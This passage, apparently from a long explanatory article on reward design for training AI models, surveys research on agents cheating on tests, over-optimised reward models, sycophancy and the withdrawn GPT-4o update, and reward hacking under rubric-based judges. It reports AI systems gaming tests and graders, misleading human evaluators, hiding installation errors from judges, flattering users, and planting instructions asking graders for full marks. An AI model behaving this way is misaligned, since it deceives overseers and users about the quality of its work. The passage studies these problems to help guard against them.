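A single model's cheating rate can vary as much between tests as Gray Swan's rates vary between models. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranged from 0% to 34.5% depending on the warning. They also ran this model and three others on two benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the model that checks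 the records for cheating may miss some cases.

Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the researchers' own benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent will behave well in a different setting.

### Do better tests close the gap?

Better tests can close the part of the gap caused by incorrect behavior. Once a maintainer notices that a patch loses a cent on a bill of 101, anyone can write a test that catches the same fault in later patches. Tests could also catch the faults in many of the patches in METR's study that failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

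Adding tests can cause more valid solutions to fail. Suppose each test is based on how one person's solution behaves, and has a 2% chance of rejecting a different but valid solution, independently of the other tests. Ten such tests would reject about 18% of valid solutions, and 50 would reject about 64%. Tests that check only what the instructions require avoid this problem, but they take more thought to write.

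Deliberate exploitation is harder to prevent, partly because there are so many weaknesses to find. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models looked for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, without seeing the checkers' code. The researchers had told the models to look for shortcuts, so this figure shows how many tasks are open to attack rather than how often agents would attack them unprompted.

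When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful exploitation fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks, though they could still write code that recognised the tests. Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Letting agents submit several times and telling them which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

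There is some direct evidence that agents blocked from one way of cheating turn to another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent it. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, and it wrote in its reasoning that the ban did not mention running the files.

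Even so, total cheating fell by about three quarters in Kouremetis's study, so most of it did not move elsewhere. These experiments also held the models fixed, whereas training against an improved test gives a model many more chances to find any remaining weakness.

When agents work in teams, a test that catches an exploit may not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's submissions. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". Developers may therefore need to remove rejected exploits from the shared record as well as refuse to count them.

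Code quality is the part of the gap that tests are least likely to close. A program can check formatting and flag very long functions, but it takes judgment to decide whether a patch is needlessly complicated or will be hard to maintain. Economics suggests that people paid for only one measurable part of a job may neglect the rest, so developers who reward only passing tests may make code quality worse. Asking maintainers to grade the code introduces a different kind of error, since METR's four reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

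## Reward models learned from human preferences

A maintainer can tell whether a patch is needlessly complicated, but nobody can review the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

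### From comparisons to scores

The judgments are usually choices between two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person chose the second answer.

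A reward model gives each response a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, so a reward model has no natural pass mark.

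To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, or score. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer A to B, and 80 of 100 prefer B to C. The best-fitting difference in scores is about 1.39 for each pair, so the model predicts that 94% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two.

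The reward model also has to score new responses, so it needs to learn which features people care about. The PRISM choice doesn't show which features those are, because the preferred answer was correct but also longer and more cautious.

Finally, developers train the language model to raise its average score, minus the same kind of penalty for drifting from the starting model that answer-key training uses. With *β* as the weight of the penalty, an idealised model ends up with

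new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × *e*^(score ÷ *β*)

A small *β* means a weak penalty, which lets high-scoring responses take over.

### What the scores inherit

A trained reward model applies a fixed calculation, as a mechanical check does, but that calculation is learned from people's comparisons. If those people preferred clear warnings to unclear ones, the reward model can learn to score unclear warnings lower without anyone having defined "clear".

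A reward model also learns from disagreements between people, and training can then nearly erase the minority view. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. The reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.41 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the KL penalty weight *β* is 0.1, the trained model gives the blunt one 98% of the time.

Reward models also inherit biases from human judges. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model favouring answers that agree with the user may accurately reflect its judges' preferences, whereas the same bias in a unit test or proof checker would be a specification error.

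A reward model also makes different errors from an answer checker. It gives almost every attempt a different score, even on tasks with no right answer, so its signal is much denser than a checker's pass or fail. In the earlier problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, a reward model might accept "forty-seven" and mark down the solution in which two miscounts cancelled out. The checker got both wrong because it only compared final answers with the key. But a reward model might also give a high score to a fluent, well-organised derivation of 53, which the checker would always reject.

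### Over-optimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The worst response is rare, but it has a feature that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which the overrated feature was an apology.

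The table uses the example's starting probabilities and qualities, with invented scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

| Penalty weight *β* | Good response | Fair response | Overrated response | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

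The learned score rises all the way down the table, while true quality rises and then falls. This is called over-optimisation. A test on typical outputs before training would have found little wrong, because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's responses changes as the model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* responses and a program returns the one with the highest score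 from the smaller reward model.

They measured drift as *d*, the square root of the distance used in the penalty. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gain peaks at *d* = *a* ÷ 2*b* and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

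Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the decline in true quality. In a simple model of noise, true quality increases less than the learned score does, but it keeps increasing. A decline is more likely when training pushes outputs beyond the range of the original comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in that range, a reward model may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

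Later work has shown that an imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites a 2025 analysis of best-of-*n* and similar methods in which true quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

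Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of data can support. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

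Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less drift wastes information, while allowing more risks over-optimisation. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted some of the noisy results equally well. They tested best-of-*n* and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but not human preferences or full training.

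*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent it. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

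Most of these experiments use another model as the standard of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) instead compared a proxy reward with the accuracy of answers to legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes.

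### Approval without correctness

Researchers can use a gold model to detect when a learned score diverges from its judges' preferences, but not to check whether the judges are right. Training may also produce outputs that mislead the judges.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

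| Task | Training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | False passes before | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

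Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-pass rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

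The programming reward was a mechanical check, with no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and it reproduced the weakness of their testing. When the researchers trained on the true answers or the full test suite instead, correctness improved and false passes rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

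The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. More time or expertise might reduce the effect, but the study did not test this.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. Human comparisons can encourage it, though the evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, other things being equal, one widely used set of comparisons somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, but also favoured truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

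Training can magnify even a small bias. Shapira and colleagues proved that optimisation increases sycophancy when agreement with false beliefs is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting it, and *β* is 0.1. Training would then raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 97%, or from 1% to 60%. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to keep agreement from becoming more frequent.

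In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

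The update had done well in automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on users' approval of the responses. The testers also used judgment, but they were judging whether the model behaved as it should, which users who enjoy a compliment may not consider.

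### Judges who see only part of what happened

A careful and unbiased judge can still reward the wrong thing if they cannot see all of the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an agent installs software and a person judges it from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation.

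In an example with invented values, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −3, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so the judge values the log at −0.4.

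| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF maximises value as the judge sees it, so it favours hiding errors even with unlimited comparisons. Showing errors would look better to the judge only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 75%.

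In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the alternative partly because the judge overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to stop the judge underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They proved that if what the judge sees depends only on what happened, any suboptimal policy that RLHF leads to must show at least one of these faults relative to an optimal policy that RLHF would reject.

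Developers could try to correct for judges' beliefs about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that people rewarded for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers knew that the judges believed the hand was grasping the ball, they could attribute the approval to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position.

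Correcting for the judge's beliefs doesn't always work, even if developers know those beliefs exactly. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons how the judge values each case. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. Correcting for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

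Lang and Forré also distinguish seeing the work from being able to assess it. A person may see every line of a proof and still not know whether it is correct. A fuller log would help the judge assess the software installation but not the proof. Assessing the proof would require some form of scalable oversight.

### Whether to keep learned judgment

The main argument for reward models is that people can't write a mechanical check for most of what they want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues made this case in 2018 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Answering emails and running a business don't come with a score, and the person who wants them done may have only an implicit idea of success. But people learn each other's intentions without formal definitions, and image classifiers learned to tell cats and dogs apart from labelled examples. Leike and colleagues also noted that hand-written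 measures of translation and image quality gave poor results when researchers optimised them directly.

One reply is that a reward model can recognise ordinary examples much more easily than it can stay accurate when an agent optimises against it. Leike and colleagues accepted that learned models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them. They planned to keep collecting feedback while the agent trained, so that people would see its new behaviour. This partly answers the objection, but it requires some of the human labour that a reward model is meant to save, and it works only if people recognise the new faults.

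Their argument also relies on the disputed assumption that checking work is usually easier than doing it. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. Wen and colleagues' reading task is close to this exception, since the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Training made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Asking for an explanation helps only if the judge can tell a good one from a bad one in the time available.

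*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. According to the paper, asking "which response is better?" reduces everything a person values to one choice, and that choice still favors agreement with the user because responses that agree tend to seem better.

Different judges or instructions could reduce a bias that the current judges share, because the comparisons also reward truthfulness and the size of the bias varies between datasets. More data from the same judges would preserve the bias. Developers can also measure how much agreement raises the reward and subtract that amount, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

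*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* favours negative constraints, which state what a response must not do. Some of these are easy to check, such as a ban on inventing quotations from a supplied document. A ban on flattery is harder to check because a judge must decide whether "your plan is excellent" is flattery or a fair opinion of a good plan. Developers can have a model grade responses against each written constraint, but the model has to make the same judgment.

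## Rubrics scored by a model

A list of written constraints that a model grades one at a time is a simple rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022. In it, a model chose between responses by following a list of written principles that was the same for every prompt, and its choices replaced human ones as training feedback. Developers now often give each prompt its own list, so a question about a twisted ankle has items about ankles.

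### How a rubric becomes a reward

Either experts or a model can write the rubric items. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 of them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Few training projects can afford that, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics, mostly from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics had 7.5 items on average.

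The models that wrote the items also labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, a model judge reads each response and answers yes or no to every item. A program then computes

reward = weight of the satisfied items ÷ weight of all items

Suppose someone asks whether a twisted ankle needs an X-ray, and the model replies: "Probably not if you can walk on it. Get one if it's very sore around the bone. Keep it raised and put ice on it." The table shows how two judges might apply an invented rubric to this reply.

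| Item | Weight | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get an X-ray if you can't take four steps | 1.0 | Yes, the reply implies it | No, the reply never says it |
| Says to get an X-ray if pressing on the ankle bone hurts | 1.0 | Yes, it mentions a sore bone | No, soreness isn't pain when pressed |
| Advises resting the ankle and raising it | 0.7 | Yes, it says to raise it | No, it doesn't mention rest |
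| Uses language a layperson can follow | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids false reassurance | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 3.9 ÷ 3.9 = 1.00 | 1.2 ÷ 3.9 = 0.31 |

Only the last row is mechanical. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but that won't settle whether "if you can walk on it" tells people what to do if they can't. Choosing the items and weights also took judgment.

### What rubric training gained

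Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As a baseline, they also trained it on a single score from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

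| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric produced about two thirds of the total gain. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points.

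GPT-4o-mini graded both the training outputs and the main HealthBench tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that benchmark has an answer key.

The best method in these experiments was to show the judge the whole rubric and have it give one overall score. This replaced the fixed-weight formula above, which was the only mechanical step.

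### Does a list of items turn judgment into checking?

Rubrics are meant to replace a hard question, such as whether a medical answer is good, with several easy ones. This works if the rubric covers everything that matters, each item is easier to judge than the whole answer, and the answer's quality is the sum of its scores on the items.

Adding up items lets small merits make up for a serious fault. In the ankle example, a reply could tell someone who can't walk to wait a month and still score 0.51 by satisfying the second, third and fourth items. A reply that said only "see a doctor today" would satisfy the last two items and score 0.31. Items may also depend on each other, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, and a plain sum doesn't account for this.

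*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some evidence that experts judge quality better by comparing answers than by scoring them with a rubric. For 30 legal tasks, practising lawyers assessed answers that models had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they used a rubric, the average correlation was only 0.150.

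This result probably overstates the weakness of rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that the prompts used to create the three levels changed every aspect of quality at once, and that nobody had tested the rubrics on graded answers. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, which rubrics capture well. On US law exams, a judge that used a rubric while comparing answers did about as well as one that scored each answer separately.

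Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible goal that the resulting scores don't predict at all. The proof doesn't show that people's actual goals are like this, and writing a new rubric for each prompt avoids relying on one list for everything. But the new rubrics can be poor. In one study that the survey cites, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on format and length and miss unstated requirements such as safety. In another study it cites, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

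Some rubric items, such as whether a reply mentions ice, are easier to judge than the whole answer. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* quotes a medical item that requires the answer to contain "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", and judging that takes about as much medical knowledge as judging the whole answer.

Even so, rubrics seem to help judges. Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of various sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

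Strong models still make mistakes on rubric items that look almost mechanical. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly judged that a research report met an item requiring all information to come from 2019 to 2023, and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly passed a coding task on an item requiring the text shown to users to be in Chinese.

### Biases of model judges

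In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of items across eight runs. But a judge can be consistently wrong, for example by always accepting "if you can walk on it" as advice for people who can't walk.

Some models score their own answers too highly when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one of Google's Gemma models overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was comparatively low on items about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

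The form of the question also affects the scores. Judges that compare two answers may favour the longer one or the one in a particular position. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judges' scores bunch at the extremes when they use graded scales instead of yes-or-no items. A response can also contain instructions to the judge, such as a request for full marks. *SoK* cites tests in which such attacks on rubric graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

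Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three language models and found it less accurate than the best comparable single judge on every set of tasks, by up to 14.7 points. The median was also wrong in the same way on all 83 items where another grader was confidently wrong. Some individual judges still do well. On 50 HealthBench items that at least three physicians had graded, a Gemini model scored 86.5% for agreement with them, 0.8 points below the physicians' own figure, while another model scored 62.7%.

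A model trained against a biased judge can learn to exploit the bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge to see when a small Qwen model would begin to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, a particular format or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. In the instruction-following experiments, exploitation began around step 116 for certain words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Features that often appeared in good answers early in training spread fastest, presumably because the unbiased part of the reward also reinforced them.

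An added bias could leave the model worse than it was before training. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

### Rubric reward hacking

In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI, some of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric.

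The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

#### Errors by the judge

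Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the items newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models.

| Training judge | Medical items wrongly accepted | Science items wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was false. The model's HealthBench score, graded by a different model, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. When trained with the strong judge, the model kept most of its gain to the end. Models two and four times larger showed the same growth in wrongly accepted items when trained on medical prompts with the weak judge.

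The three disputed items in the ankle example illustrate the main types of error. In 36.0% of the 53,447 wrongly accepted items, the response met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it, and in 29.4% it accepted something related to the requirement but different. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

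The researchers also found a way to tell, without consulting the panel, when to stop training. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses were for the model without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end of training.

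#### Gaps in the rubric

A strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The researchers had the three panel models compare responses from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but chose the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The choice reversed in this way on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie.

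The judges without rubrics also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a warning or clear formatting, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer about ankles, but not every false or irrelevant statement that might appear in one. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They met more of the criteria for content and slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults, and they made more incorrect claims.

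The study doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric for comparison. They also ran each configuration only once. The judges without rubrics were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. No doctors compared the two models' responses, so patients or physicians might still value the extra completeness more than the panel did.

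This problem was also much smaller with a stronger judge. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even with the strong judge, the original model still won most comparisons.

### Making the rubric harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every training step, so that no single trick would always earn reward. All attempts at the same prompt were scored on the same items. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate benchmarks. In the late stages of science training, the largest model averaged 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with about half the items left out. In medicine, the averages were 28.2% and 30.1%.

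Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With the full rubric, the science model reached 67.5% before it deteriorated, so stopping there would have worked better than continuing with dropout. But knowing when to stop requires a second judge or a measure like the Scale AI team's gap.

Developers can also repair the rubric itself. Some methods add items during training in response to what the model does, so they can address only faults that have already appeared. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates exploits before training starts and adds items to catch them.

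### Code for the checkable items

A program can check some rubric items while a judge scores the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. For an item such as the time shown on a clock, a model copies the time from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The copying model isn't given the correct value, so it can't fill in that value by mistake. A model judge scores items that depend on meaning.

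Across 15 benchmarks, this approach scored 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher on average than training with answer checks alone, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the items combined into a reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the program alone. To isolate the program's effect, Yu and colleagues tested the grader on responses designed to cause errors.

| Type of response | False passes with the program | False passes with a model alone |
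|---|---|---|
| Never gives a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would not have shown the benefit. The improvement is modest because a model still has to find the answer in the response, and it can report an answer that the response doesn't contain.

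Yu and colleagues also gave no reward to any response that clearly failed an essential item. This rule would lower the dangerous ankle reply's score from 0.51 to 0, but "see a doctor today" would also get 0 because it omits both essential items.

### Testing a rubric against experts

Experts can grade enough attempts to test a rubric, even though they can't grade every one. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team used expert grades at the investment company Vanguard to train a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted items, such as whether a rewrite kept the user's meaning. Before training, the team compared the judge model's scores with expert grades it had held back,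 to confirm that the rubric ranked good rewrites above poor ones.

The reward combined the rubric score with a computed measure of whether the search found a passage containing the answer. The test used a public set of questions with known answers, so the researchers could check the results mechanically.

| Method | Searches with the answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% |
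| Trained on a pass-or-fail search reward | 67.96% |
| Trained on a graded search reward | 71.94% |
| Trained on the graded search reward and the rubric | 73.62% to 74.00% |

The range in the last row covers three weights for the rubric, so the result didn't depend much on the weight. Two judges that had no rubric and took no part in training also gave higher scores to answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches, though the average rose only from about 0.743 to 0.755 on a 0-to-1 scale.

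These results support adding the rubric, but they don't show how much the expert check contributed, because the team didn't also train on an unchecked rubric. The check on 100 examples also covers only the kinds of rewrite that existed before training. The computed search score provides some protection during training, because a rewrite that scores well with the judge but retrieves nothing useful loses part of its reward.

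### Comparisons instead of scores

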